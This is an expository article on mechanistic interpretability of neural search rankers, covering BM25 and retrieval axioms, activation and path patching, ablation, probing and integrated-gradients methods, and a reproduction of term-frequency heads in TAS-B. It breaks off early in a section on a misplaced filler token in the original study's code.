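# Mechanistic interpretability of neural ranking models and the reproducibility of their features across architectures

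## What do neural rankers compute, and when do two of them share a feature?

A neural ranker is a neural network that scores a document's relevance to a query, and a search system orders its documents by those scores. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out, from a trained network's weights and internal values, which steps lead from its input to its output. Chen, Merullo and Eickhoff (2024) applied this to ranking in *Axiomatic Causal Interventions for Reverse Engineering Relevance Computation in Neural Retrieval Models*, tracing part of one small ranker's score to a few of its components. Other researchers have since traced other parts of the score in other rankers, mostly one model at a time. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026) write in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?* that the field has largely overlooked whether such findings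 carry over to other models and datasets. Answering this requires knowing what a ranker computes and when two rankers share a feature, meaning a property of the query, the document or the pair that a ranker represents internally.

### One query, two passages, five kinds of ranker

Chen and colleagues use the example query "average snowfall nyc" and the passage "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC." A collection might also hold the passage "New York gets about thirty inches of snow in a typical winter." Both passages answer the query with nearly the same figure. The first contains all three query words but the second contains none, so a method that only counts shared words would score the second no higher than an unrelated passage. A good neural ranker should put both near the top.

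Rankers differ in how they combine the query and the passage. A *bi-encoder* turns each into a separate vector and compares the two vectors, usually by their dot product. Since the passage vector does not depend on the query, a search engine can compute it in advance. A *cross-encoder* processes the query and passage together and outputs a single score. Because it has to run again for every pair, it is usually used to reorder a short list that a faster method has retrieved. Vast and colleagues describe cross-encoders as the most effective and least efficient models in the field.

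A *late-interaction model*, such as ColBERT, encodes the texts separately but keeps a vector for every token (a word or a piece of one) and compares the texts token by token. A *learned sparse retriever*, such as SPLADE, represents each text as learned weights on vocabulary terms, possibly including terms that the text does not contain, and computes the score from the terms that have weight in both texts. An *LLM reranker* is a large language model that reorders a short list, either after fine-tuning or by following instructions in a prompt. Some LLM rerankers score each passage, while others write out the new order as text.

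### Inside the network

All the rankers discussed here are transformers, the network design behind both BERT (Google's 2018 language model) and current large language models. A transformer first looks up a vector for each token in a table called the embedding matrix. It then passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The *attention heads* move information between tokens. For each token, a head computes positive weights that sum to one over the tokens available to that token, then mixes information from them in those proportions. The *feed-forward layer* (also called an "MLP") transforms each token's vector separately.

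Neither part replaces the vector it works on. Each adds its output to a running total, the *residual stream*. If $x$ is the stream at the start of a layer, then, leaving out a rescaling step, the layer computes

$$x' = x + \text{heads}(x), \qquad x'' = x' + \text{feedforward}(x').$$

Because of this addition, the output of an early head can remain in the stream until a much later head reads it, so it makes sense to look for routes between particular components. The usual label for a head is layer.head, counted from zero, so 4.9 is head 9 of layer 4.

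Many BERT-family rankers place a special token, [CLS], in front of the text and compute the score from its final vector. TAS-B, the bi-encoder that Chen and colleagues studied, has six layers of twelve heads and compares the query's [CLS] vector with the passage's. The cross-encoder in Lu, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), *Cross-Encoder Rediscovers a Semantic Variant of BM25*, is a twelve-layer model of the MiniLM type. It receives [CLS], the query and the passage in one sequence, with a separator token after each text, and a small classifier turns the final [CLS] vector into the score. In both designs, information must reach a [CLS] vector by the last layer to affect the score. Only the cross-encoder's heads can link a query word directly to a passage word, because TAS-B never puts the two texts in the same sequence.

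Most of these rankers were trained on MS MARCO, a Microsoft dataset of real search questions and web passages. TREC Deep Learning, an evaluation series that began in 2019, provides fuller human relevance judgements for a much smaller set of queries. Tests on BEIR, a collection of search datasets from many domains, exposed a gap between rankers' performance on material like their training data and their performance elsewhere. Vast and colleagues note that this gap is smaller for cross-encoders than for bi-encoders. A feature measured only on MS MARCO may therefore reflect the dataset as much as the ranker.

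### BM25

Anyone who looks for a mechanism needs some idea of what the mechanism might be. For ranking, most such ideas come from BM25, a scoring formula of the 1990s that involves no neural network and still serves as a standard baseline. Fang, Tao and Zhai (2004), in *A Formal Study of Information Retrieval Heuristics*, analyse it under the name Okapi. For a query that contains each of its words once, their version is

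$$\text{score}(q,d)=\sum_{w\in q\cap d}\ln\frac{N-df(w)+0.5}{df(w)+0.5}\cdot\frac{(k_1+1)\,c(w,d)}{k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|d|}{avdl}\right)+c(w,d)}$$

The sum runs over the words $w$ that occur in both the query $q$ and the document $d$. $N$ is the number of documents in the collection, and $df(w)$ is the number that contain $w$. The logarithm, called the inverse document frequency (IDF), is therefore larger for rarer words. The term frequency $c(w,d)$ is the number of times $w$ occurs in $d$. $|d|$ is the length of the document, and $avdl$ is the average document length in the collection. The constant $k_1$, normally between 1 and 2, controls how quickly repeated occurrences of a word add less to the score, and the constant $b$, usually 0.75, controls how strongly document length affects the score.

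In a document of average length, the bracket after $k_1$ equals 1, and with $k_1 = 1.2$ the second fraction becomes $2.2c/(1.2+c)$. One occurrence of a word gives $2.2/2.2 = 1.00$, two give $4.4/3.2 = 1.38$, and three give $6.6/4.2 = 1.57$. The fraction stays below 2.2 however often the word occurs, an effect known as saturation. In a document twice the average length, with $b = 0.75$, a single occurrence gives $2.2/3.1 = 0.71$.

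The IDF weight then multiplies these values. In a collection of a million passages, a word that occurs in 1,000 of them has an IDF of about 6.9, and one that occurs in 100,000 has an IDF of about 2.2. A single occurrence of the rarer word therefore adds about 6.9 to the score of an average-length passage, while the more common word can add at most about 4.8, however often it appears.

### The axioms

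Fang and colleagues proposed constraints that any reasonable scoring function should satisfy, whatever its formula. Later researchers call these constraints retrieval axioms, but Fang and colleagues offered them only as necessary conditions, so a function may meet every one of them and still rank badly. Four of the five axioms that matter here come from their paper. The fifth, STMC1, comes from *Semantic Term Matching in Axiomatic Approaches to Information Retrieval* (Fang and Zhai, 2006).

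| Axiom | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TFC1 | Of two equally long documents, the one with more occurrences of the query word scores higher. | Three occurrences of "snowfall" beat two. |
| TFC2 | Each further occurrence adds less than the one before. | The step from 1 occurrence to 2 adds more than the step from 100 to 101. |
| TDC | With length and the total number of query-word occurrences equal, the document with more of the rarer word scores at least as high. | "Snowfall" counts for more than "average". |
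| LNC1 | An extra word that is not in the query never raises the score. | A remark about ice cream does not help a weather report. |
| STMC1 | If two one-word documents both lack the query word, the one closer to it in meaning scores higher. | For "car", "vehicle" beats "fish". |

Lu and colleagues match the axioms to the parts of BM25: TFC1 to the term frequency, TFC2 to $k_1$, TDC to the IDF and LNC1 to $b$. They place STMC1 beside TFC1, as a "soft" term frequency that also counts similar words. BM25 has no corresponding part, so it gives the thirty-inches passage a score of zero. BM25 also doesn't always satisfy TFC1, because when more than half of the documents contain a word, the logarithm in the IDF turns negative and each further occurrence lowers the score.

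The axioms are useful to interpretability research because each one can be turned into an experiment. To test TFC1, Chen and colleagues append "snowfall" to one copy of the passage and the filler word "a" to another, so that the copies have the same length and differ, as nearly as possible, only in how often the query word occurs. Such a diagnostic pair isolates the property very well, but the passage with the added noun is unnatural, and a ranker may respond to it differently than to a passage that uses "snowfall" twice in ordinary sentences.

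### Four things that "the same feature" can mean

Suppose two rankers both raise a passage's score when "snowfall" appears in it one more time. A researcher who reports that they share a term-frequency feature may be making a claim about the rankers' behaviour, the information they encode, where they encode it, or its causal role.

The behavioural claim is that the two rankers' scores respond similarly to the same change in text. Testing it requires only the scores. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, call this functional similarity and distinguish it from representational similarity, which concerns the networks' internal values. If two networks differ in their outputs, they must also differ internally at some layer, unless the final step alone accounts for the difference. However, networks with similar outputs may still differ internally.

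Two rankers encode the same information, such as the number of times a query term occurs in a document, if it can be recovered from the internal values of each. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a small model trained to predict the count from those values. A successful probe shows that the count is recoverable, but the ranker may not use it to compute the score.

Layer and head numbers do not reliably identify the same place in two different rankers. Layer 4 is the second-to-last layer in TAS-B, but it comes before the middle of a twelve-layer model. Head numbers are arbitrary, because swapping the numbers of two heads in a layer, along with their weights, would leave the network's computation unchanged. Klabunde and colleagues make the same point about the numbering of single neurons. Two heads labelled 4.9 in separately trained rankers may therefore have nothing else in common.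 A claim about place has to rest on something other than these numbers, such as relative depth or the kind of component involved.

The strongest claim is that the internal count plays the same causal role in both rankers, so that changing it by hand changes both scores through similar steps. Activation patching, which copies an internal value from one run of a model into another, provides causal evidence of this kind. A causal finding also shows that the patched component in each ranker carries the relevant information, at least for the inputs tested, because a component cannot pass on a difference that it does not carry. It does not show that the components are in the same place, since the two rankers could perform the same computation at different depths.

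Term frequency shows how the claim about behaviour can hold while the causal claim fails, even in classical ranking formulas. Besides BM25, Fang and colleagues analyse pivoted normalisation and the Dirichlet method. The count $c$ enters the score as $1+\ln(1+\ln c)$ in pivoted normalisation and as $\ln(1+c/m)$ in the Dirichlet method, where $m$ depends on how common the word is in the collection. All three formulas obey TFC1 and TFC2, provided that the IDF is positive in BM25. The table gives a word's contribution in a document of average length, as a multiple of the contribution from a single occurrence, with $k_1 = 1.2$ and $m = 0.2$.

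| Occurrences | BM25 | Pivoted | Dirichlet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.38 | 1.53 | 1.34 |
| 3 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 2.17 | 2.72 | 3.47 |

BM25 and Dirichlet scores are nearly indistinguishable for up to three occurrences of a term. An experimenter who appended a word or two to each passage and compared the scores would correctly conclude that the two formulas behave alike on these inputs. But BM25 divides the count by the count plus a constant, and raising that denominator by hand lowers the score. The Dirichlet formula has no such denominator, a difference that noticeably affects the scores only at counts that few real passages reach.

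The two neural rankers introduced above differ in a similar way. In TAS-B, Chen and colleagues found heads that detect repeated words within the passage. In the MiniLM cross-encoder, Lu and colleagues found heads through which query words attend to identical or similar words in the passage. An extra occurrence of a query word can raise the score in both models. If each model is run on the passage without the query, the TAS-B heads behave as before, because TAS-B already processes the passage separately from the query, but the cross-encoder heads have no query words left to match. The two mechanisms are therefore different on a strict reading, but the same on a looser one that requires only that some heads link matching tokens and that the score depends on them. Either reading is defensible, but a paper that reports a shared mechanism should state which one it uses.

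Even within a single ranker, a component's effect on the score may depend on the test. In *Reproducing and Extending Causal Insights Into Term Frequency Computation in Neural Rankers*, Van Marken and Petcu (2025) patched individual heads of TAS-B and found that heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 raised the score when the extra query word was at the end of the passage but lowered it when the word was at the beginning.

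In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, a study outside search, Sun and Toneva (2026) deliberately built transformers that behave alike but use different methods. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains every number from 1 to 10. Of the six transformers they hard-coded, four sort the list and check the result, and two look for duplicates, since a list of ten that repeats one number must lack another. They then generated 100 variants of each that keep the same method. All 600 variants reached at least 96 per cent accuracy, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy alone which method a model used.

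Trained models show the same thing. GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models, can both complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" with "Mary". But the earlier studies that Sun and Toneva draw on found one mechanism in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models, and each family used the same mechanism at every size examined. If rankers are similar in this way, agreement between a small and a large model from one family is weaker evidence of a general feature than agreement between families.

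Causal evidence is also ambiguous. Sun and Toneva cite work showing that one set of components may fit several high-level algorithms, and that one algorithm may have several implementations. Lu and colleagues compare their cross-encoder with BM25 because BM25 is well known, but they allow that the model may also implement other term-matching formulas. They mention query likelihood, the family that includes the Dirichlet formula, as one alternative.

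### Reproduction and cross-model replication

A *reproduction* repeats a published analysis on the same model. A *cross-model replication* runs the same test of the same claim on a different model. Search researchers have sometimes pursued both kinds of aim in one study. Yang and Lin (2019), for example, set out to reproduce and generalise Fang and Zhai's work on semantic matching.

Van Marken and Petcu's study is a reproduction of Chen and colleagues' work, using the same model, TAS-B, and a revised version of the original code. They again traced the model's response to an extra query word to particular attention heads, though they identified three rather than the original four. They also tested TFC2 on TAS-B, but this was a new claim and so neither a reproduction nor a replication. Vast and colleagues come much closer to cross-model replication. They ran the same experiments on three BERT-based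 cross-encoders that differ in size and pre-training, and found that the three do not all gather relevance information into [CLS] in the same way.

The distinction matters most when a result fails to appear. If it fails on the same model, with the same data and settings, something is wrong with one of the two analyses. If it fails on a different model, the original finding may be correct but apply to fewer models than readers assumed, or the test may measure something different in the new architecture. Reproducing a result on TAS-B, however many times, also doesn't show whether any other bi-encoder works the same way.

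A replication also needs a claim that researchers can test on models other than the first. "Heads 0.9, 1.6 and 2.3 carry term frequency" is too specific, because those numbers identify particular heads only in TAS-B. Researchers could instead test a more general claim on any bi-encoder built from transformer layers, such as "Some heads in the early layers link repeated words, and patching in their output from the passage with the extra word raises the score."

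## How do researchers trace a ranking score to parts of the model?

A researcher who claims that patching in a head's output raises the score needs two inputs that differ in the property under study and a way to change one part of the network while leaving the rest unchanged. Researchers usually derive the inputs from the retrieval axioms and make the change by activation patching. Less demanding methods work on ordinary queries and passages, and some change nothing inside the network, but they support weaker conclusions about what a component does.

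### Building a diagnostic pair

Chen and colleagues build two versions of the pairs for TFC1. The injection version is the pair described earlier, in which one copy of the passage ends in a randomly chosen query word, "snowfall", and the other ends in the filler "a". In the replacement version, they compare the original passage with a copy that has the filler in place of every occurrence of the chosen word.

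The copy with the query word and the copy with the filler must have the same number of tokens. Length alone can affect the score, and patching replaces the vector at one token position with the vector from the same position in the other copy. A query word that the tokenizer splits into three pieces needs three fillers. The filler should also leave the score almost unchanged. If the filler "a" lowers the score by one point, the gap between the copies overstates the effect of the query word "snowfall" by one point.

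Chen and colleagues started with about 6,800 MS MARCO queries, each with 100 retrieved passages, and kept the 100 queries whose scores changed most when they altered the passages. This gave them large score changes to trace, but the attention heads that matter for these queries may matter less for typical ones.

Pairs for other axioms take more work to build. For STMC1, Lu and colleagues appended a related word, such as "Toronto" to a passage about Quebec. They asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, for 20 candidates and chose the one with the highest similarity in the cross-encoder's own embeddings, so the same method could produce different words for a different ranker. For TFC2, they had GPT-4o write five sentences that each began with a pronoun, then put the query word back into one sentence after another. For LNC1, they appended up to five unrelated sentences to make the lengths differ.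 They built no pairs for TDC and looked for IDF by other means.

Pairs can also come from text that people wrote. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) used an existing dataset of 118 search queries, each with a relevant and a non-relevant document in male, female and neutral wording. The researchers edited the texts so that those in a pair had the same number of tokens. For example, "moms" becomes two tokens but "parents" is one, so they changed "moms" to "mothers". Where they found no substitute, they padded the shorter text.

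### Activation patching, run by run

Activation patching runs the model three times. In the *baseline run*, the ranker scores the passage that ends in "a", and the researcher records the score. In the *perturbed run*, it scores the passage that ends in "snowfall", and the researcher stores the score and all the internal values. In the *patched run*, the ranker processes the baseline passage again, but the researcher overwrites the output of one component, such as an attention head, with the value stored from the perturbed run. The later layers then compute as usual and produce a new score.

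The usual measure of the effect is the share of the score gap that the patch closes:

$$\text{effect}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{baseline}}{\text{perturbed}-\text{baseline}}$$

If the three scores are 10 (baseline), 14 (perturbed) and 13 (patched), the effect is $(13-10)/(14-10)=0.75$. A value of 0 means that the patch didn't change the baseline score, and a value of 1 means that it reproduced the full difference between the baseline and perturbed scores. The value can also be negative or exceed 1. An effect of 0.75 doesn't mean that the head is responsible for three quarters of the difference, because patching a different head might also give 0.75.

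Researchers can patch the residual stream, a layer's combined attention output, a single head or a feed-forward layer, at one token position or at all of them. Some results are certain in advance. If the passages differ in one token, patching the residual stream at that token before the first layer turns the baseline input into the perturbed one, so the effect must be 1. In a ranker that computes its score from [CLS], patching the final [CLS] vector must also give an effect of 1. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff take an effect before the first layer as a sign that gender information is already present in the input embeddings. That is true, but it is weak evidence about the model, because texts that differ only in their words must already differ in their input embeddings. Patching the layers in between, or individual heads, can reveal more because those effects aren't known in advance.

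Chen and colleagues always copy values from the run on the passage with the higher expected score into the run on the other passage, so in the replacement version the values come from the untouched passage. *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a guide to the method, warns that copying in the opposite direction can give different results. Suppose either of two heads can deliver the signal from the extra word by itself. Copying one head's output from the high-scoring run into the low-scoring run raises the score, but copying its output the other way does nothing, because the other head still delivers the signal. If the score rises only when both heads deliver the signal, the results are reversed, and copying one head at a time from the high-scoring run into the low-scoring run finds neither head.

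Activation patching estimates each component's natural indirect effect, which is the change in the output when only that component takes the value it would have had under the other input. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show that this method has a general weakness, because interactions between components can make its conclusions depend on the prompt and can cause researchers who rank components one at a time to miss a mechanism. A large effect is therefore good evidence that a head matters for the pairs tested, but a head with a small effect may matter too.

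### When the score gap is small

The simple ratio fails when the two passages score almost the same. If the baseline scores 10 and the perturbed passage 10.02, a patch that moves the score to 10.5 has an effect of $0.5/0.02=25$. One such pair among 99 ordinary pairs with an effect of 0.75 raises the average from 0.75 to 0.99. Polyakov, Chen and Eickhoff (2025), in *Towards Best Practices of Axiomatic Activation Patching in Information Retrieval*, introduced a metric that prevents this. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, who use it in their gender study, give it as

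$$\text{PE}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{baseline}}{\sqrt{1+(\text{perturbed}-\text{baseline})^2}}$$

where "baseline" stands for whichever text scores lower. The denominator can't fall below 1, so a tiny gap no longer inflates the result. When the gap is large, the added 1 hardly matters and the two metrics nearly agree.

| Baseline | Perturbed | Patched | Simple ratio | Corrected metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
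| 10 | 14 | 13 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 14 | 14 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 11 | 11 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 10.02 | 10.5 | 25.00 | 0.50 |

The correction makes the metric depend on the size of the gap. In the second, third and fourth rows the patch closes the gap completely, yet the corrected value falls from 0.97 to 0.20 as the gap shrinks. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff say a value of 1 means that the patch accounts for the whole difference, but this holds only approximately and only for large gaps. The metric also depends on the scale of the scores. Multiplying all of a ranker's scores by ten leaves its rankings and the simple ratio unchanged, but raises the corrected value in the third row from 0.71 to almost 1.00. Two rankers with different score scales can therefore get different corrected values for equally complete patches.

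For cross-encoders, researchers also choose whether to measure a patch's effect on the raw score, called the logit, or on the probability often computed from it by a function that squeezes it between 0 and 1. A patch that raises the logit from 0 to 1 raises the probability by 0.23, while one that raises the logit from 4 to 5 adds only 0.01. The choice can change which parts of a model look important. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that when feed-forward outputs in GPT-2 XL were patched during factual recall, the last token of the subject's name looked more important when effects were measured by probability than by the difference between logits. It also argues that probability can miss components that push against the correct answer. Lu and colleagues measure the effects of their patches in logits.

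### Path patching

An activation patch on an early head shows its total effect, by whatever route it reaches the score. Path patching isolates one route, from a *sender* (the component whose output the researcher replaces) to a *receiver* further on. Lu and colleagues describe four passes through the model:

1. Run the baseline passage and store the internal values.
2. Run the perturbed passage and store its internal values too.
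3. Run the baseline passage again with the sender's output from pass 2. Hold every other component at its value from pass 1, except the receiver, which recomputes its output. Store that output.
4. Run the baseline passage once more with the receiver's stored output from pass 3, let the later layers compute as usual, and measure the score.

Suppose an activation patch on an early head raises the score from 10 to 13, and path patching from this head to one late head raises it from 10 to 12. The direct route between the two heads then accounts for two of the three points by itself. The remaining point may come from other routes, or it may appear only when several routes change together.

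Lu and colleagues work backwards from the logit. They first treat it as the receiver and find the heads that affect it directly. Those heads then become the receivers, and the researchers look for the heads that feed them. They follow only the heads that pass a threshold, so they don't have to test every route. Researchers choose the threshold differently. Lu and colleagues highlight heads that raise the ranking score by more than 30 per cent, while Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff keep those whose effect lies at least two standard deviations from the average over all heads. The second rule compares a head only with other heads in the same model, so a small effect can qualify, and the head-to-head effects they list range from 0.02 to 0.08. If the heads in a ranker contribute about equally, few would stand out.

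Studies also differ in what they count as "direct". Lu and colleagues describe a procedure that freezes the feed-forward layers between sender and receiver. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff let these layers recompute, so a route they count as running directly from one head to another may pass through a feed-forward layer. When tracing earlier heads, they also patch only the receiving head's value vectors, the part of its input that supplies the content it moves. This test would miss a sender that changes which tokens the receiver attends to but not that content.

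A strong path effect is evidence that the sender affects the score through the receiver, but it doesn't show what the receiver computes. To work that out, Lu and colleagues also had to examine which tokens the heads attend to.

### Ablation

In ablation, researchers remove a component and measure what changes. The simplest way is to set a head's output to zero, but this can give the later layers an input unlike any from training. In *mean ablation*, they replace the output with its average. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff take this average over all token positions and all documents in their dataset, then check whether the score gap between the male, female and neutral versions shrinks.

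If removing a head shrinks the score gap, the ranker relies on that head for part of the gap. The head may not be specific to the property, since removing a head that amplifies every kind of difference would also shrink the gap. If the gap stays the same, another head may carry the same information.

In the gender study, mean ablation reduced the score differences overall, but it failed on the pairs with the largest gaps between a gendered and a neutral version. Many of these had the neutral word in the query, as in "when is a partner too tall?" Once the researchers removed such documents, the ablation's effect became more uniform. They conclude that the identified heads carry a term-matching signal as well as a gender signal, and that this explains the failure. But if these heads carried the matching signal to the score, replacing their output with an average should have weakened it. The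 failure fits better with a matching signal that also reaches the score through components the researchers left intact. The heads' attention patterns separately support their dual role.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* recommends patching over ablation in most situations. With a diagnostic pair, a patch changes only what differs between the two texts, while ablation removes everything an attention head contributes.

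### Linear probes

A probe tests what a layer encodes without changing the ranker. For example, to test whether a layer encodes how many times "snowfall" occurs in a passage, a researcher collects the layer's [CLS] vector $h$ for many passages and fits a linear function $w\cdot h+b$ to predict the count. If the predictions are accurate on passages not used to fit the probe, a linear function can recover the count from that layer's [CLS] vector.

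Even if a probe can recover the count, the ranker may not use it. The probe may also have learnt something correlated with the count, such as the topic of the passage, and diagnostic pairs help to rule this out. A failed linear probe shows only that the count isn't available in linear form. Nonlinear probes are more powerful, but they may compute the count themselves from simpler information. Vast and colleagues chose not to use probing because its results are hard to link to the model's mechanism. They also object that a probe takes in a whole vector at once and doesn't show how important single neurons are.

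### Neuron integrated gradients

Vast and colleagues used *neuron integrated gradients* (NIG) to find the important components of their cross-encoders. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an internal value changes slightly. The gradient at the actual input can be a misleading measure of a neuron's importance. Suppose the score rises with a neuron's value until that value reaches 1, then stays flat. If the actual value is 2, the gradient is 0, even though the neuron caused the whole rise.

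NIG avoids this by adding up the gradients along a path. It starts from a neutral input $x'$ and moves in a straight line to the real input $x$, so that the input at step $t$ is $x'+t(x-x')$ with $t$ running from 0 to 1. If $\gamma_y(t)$ is the value of neuron $y$ at step $t$ and $P$ is the ranker's output, the neuron's attribution is

$$\text{NIG}_y(x)=\int_0^1\frac{\partial P}{\partial \gamma_y(t)}\cdot\frac{\partial \gamma_y(t)}{\partial t}\,dt$$

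In the example, the neuron's value moves steadily from 0 to 2, and the integral is 1, which equals the rise in the score.

For images, the neutral input can be a black picture. Text has no obvious equivalent, so Vast and colleagues replace the part they want to study with padding tokens. The points between padding and real words do not correspond to any possible text, and the ranker was not trained on them. Vast and colleagues also explain why the ranker scores a relevant passage above a non-relevant one for the same query, rather than explaining the score of a single passage. They sum each neuron's attribution over the tokens, counting attention weights as neurons too, then average it over many examples and keep the neurons with the highest attributions, usually the top 1 per cent.

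A high attribution is evidence that a component contributed to the output relative to the chosen neutral input, but it doesn't show what the component contributed. In the two larger cross-encoders, attention between the query and the separator token that follows it had high NIG values. Vast and colleagues then found little important processing in the feed-forward layers at the separator positions. They suspect that the separators serve mainly as a place for heads to direct attention that isn't needed elsewhere, and they acknowledge that NIG doesn't always identify the neurons meaningful for relevance.

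### Information-bottleneck masks

NIG scores each component separately. Vast and colleagues complement it with *information-bottleneck masks*, which restrict the whole model at once. They divide the input into five parts ([CLS], the query, the document and the two separators), giving 25 possible directions of attention between parts. They then train masks to block as much of this attention as possible while preserving the ranker's predictions. The directions that remain open seem necessary for those predictions.

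Vast and colleagues measured ranking quality with the masks in place, using nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when relevant results appear near the top of the first ten. The score fell by 0.01 to 0.03 for all three models on all four TREC Deep Learning sets. For the MiniLM cross-encoder on the 2019 queries, for example, it fell from 0.74 to 0.71. None of the differences across the three models and ten datasets was statistically significant, and they conclude that the masks do no harm. But the drops on the TREC sets are so consistent that they probably reflect a real loss, even if it is too small for any single test to establish.

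The ranker performs almost as well with only the traffic that the masks leave open. Other masks might work equally well, and the unmasked ranker may also use some of the traffic that these masks block. In the largest model, Vast and colleagues struggled to train masks that blocked much traffic while keeping the ranking quality, so an open direction there is weaker evidence that the ranker needs it.

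### MechIR

Patching tools originally targeted models that generate text. *MechIR* (Parry, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python package that extends one such tool, TransformerLens, to rankers, including bi-encoders such as TAS-B and cross-encoders such as monoELECTRA. The package measures a patch's effect on the similarity between the query and document vectors for a bi-encoder, and on the logit for a cross-encoder.

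A user can patch the residual stream, attention output or feed-forward output of a layer at each token position, or patch single heads at one position or all positions. The package also loads standard search datasets, applies a user's own function to build the altered passages and plots the results. As a demonstration, Parry and colleagues ran the same tests on one bi-encoder and one cross-encoder, with 1,000 texts from the 2019 and 2020 TREC Deep Learning collections. They compared adding a random query word with adding the one with the highest IDF.

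The paper lists path patching as a future addition, and Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff wrote their own MechIR extension to support it. The paper's examples include neither late-interaction models nor learned sparse retrievers. Adding them would require deciding what to measure, since a late-interaction score combines many token comparisons and a sparse score combines many vocabulary terms.

### Stronger evidence or more models?

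Patching takes a lot of compute because each component requires a separate run for each pair. TAS-B has 72 attention heads, so testing them all on 10,000 pairs takes 720,000 patched runs. BERT-large, the basis of the largest cross-encoder that Vast and colleagues studied, has 384 heads and would require 3.84 million runs of a much bigger network. Chen and colleagues chose TAS-B partly because its small size reduced the compute required.

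Vast and colleagues argue that patching is too hard to scale for a study like theirs, which covers three cross-encoders and ten datasets. They note that most earlier studies examined a single model on a single dataset. With NIG, a single set of gradient calculations covers all the neurons. Their causal evidence comes from ablations that block attention between whole parts of the input, a coarser intervention than patching single heads. Their approach covers more models and datasets but doesn't directly link a component to a specific property. Lu and colleagues, who used path patching on one cross-encoder, value the method because it gives stronger causal evidence and traces how components work in sequence.

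Patching several models is feasible. Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff applied both activation and path patching to five bi-encoders, and report that all their code can run on a single GPU. Their dataset provides at most 708 pairs per model, so they limited computation by using fewer texts rather than a simpler method.

Researchers can also reduce computation by approximating the effect of each patch. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, estimates this effect by multiplying the change in a component's output by the gradient of the score at that output. Two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass give estimates for all the components at once. The accuracy of the estimate depends on how close to linearly the score changes with the component's output. If the score stays flat for a small change in a head's output and rises for a larger one, the estimate is zero although a real patch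 would raise the score. Vast and colleagues cite false negatives of this kind as a reason for caution.

Patching and NIG differ in the data they need as well as in computing time. Patching needs diagnostic pairs, which someone has to design for each property. NIG needs only queries with relevant and non-relevant passages, which any judged search dataset supplies. This makes NIG easy to apply widely, but an ordinary relevant passage differs from a non-relevant one in many ways at once. If NIG selects early attention heads in three rankers, those heads matter in all three, but perhaps for different reasons.

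A researcher could combine the methods by using NIG to shortlist heads in several rankers and then patching only those. Patching ten heads in BERT-large on the same 10,000 pairs would take 100,000 runs, compared with 3.84 million for every head. The heads left off the shortlist would be untested, so the procedure could confirm that a mechanism recurs in another ranker but not that it is absent.

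## How do bi-encoders track matching terms, and did the finding survive reproduction?

A bi-encoder processes the passage without the query, but it can give a repeated word more weight in the passage vector, which raises the dot product with a query containing that word. Chen and colleagues traced this effect in TAS-B to four attention heads. Two teams have since repeated the experiment, and both found at least three of the four heads again, but only when the extra word was at the end of the passage.

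### Four heads in TAS-B

Chen and colleagues sorted the token positions in their injection and replacement pairs into six classes so that they could average effects over passages with different wording. The classes are the injected token, existing occurrences of the selected query word, occurrences of the other query words, the remaining words, [CLS], and the separator. In "The average snowfall is 75 cm per year in NYC. snowfall", the last word is the injected token, the earlier "snowfall" is an existing occurrence of the selected query word, and "average" and "NYC" are other query words.

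The researchers first patched the residual stream at the start of each layer, one position at a time. In the earlier layers, the effect was concentrated where the selected word occurred. In the last two layers, 4 and 5, it moved to [CLS]. The signal had to reach [CLS] eventually, but TAS-B's design does not determine the layer at which this happens.

Chen and colleagues were surprised that the existing "snowfall" recovered more of the score than the injected one, because the injected word was the only intended difference between the two copies. They suggested that TAS-B stores most of the count at a word's first occurrence, perhaps because the training texts put titles at the start. When they injected the word at the beginning instead, the effect moved to the injected word, as this explanation predicts. The attention weights fitted this explanation less well. The injected word attended to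 earlier occurrences, but these also attended to the injected word, so Chen and colleagues concluded that the information is spread over all the occurrences.

Patching a whole layer's attention output or feed-forward output had no clear effect. Patching single attention heads did, especially heads 0.9, 1.6, 2.3 and 3.8. Patching these four raised the score to that of the passage with the extra word, and sometimes above it. The whole-layer patches covered one token position at a time, while the head patches covered all positions, which may explain why only the head patches had a clear effect.

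In heads 0.9 and 1.6, the injected word attends mainly to other occurrences of the same word, and patching these heads only at the duplicates recovered more than 75 per cent of the score gap. Heads 2.3 and 3.8 do not attend to duplicates, and patching them at any single token class recovered less than half of the gap. Chen and colleagues propose that the two early heads write a term-frequency signal into the residual stream and that the two later heads, which they call relevance composition heads, combine it with other evidence. They did not test this route with path patching, so it remains a hypothesis. They ablated all four heads, once with zeros and once with averages over each query's passages, and ranking performance dropped considerably both times.

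The heads had a large effect on the top 10 per cent of passages for each query and almost none on the bottom 10 per cent. Chen and colleagues interpret this to mean that the heads amplify an existing relevance signal but can't create one. A simpler possibility is that low-ranked passages are more likely to lack the selected query word. Every passage contained some query word, but not necessarily the selected one, and a head that links duplicates has nothing to link if the passage never mentions "snowfall". Comparing high- and low-ranked passages that all contain the selected word would separate the two explanations.

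### The misplaced filler

Van Marken and Petcu reran the experiment on TAS-B and found an error in the original code. The article places the filler "a" at the end of the baseline passage, but the code put it somewhere else.

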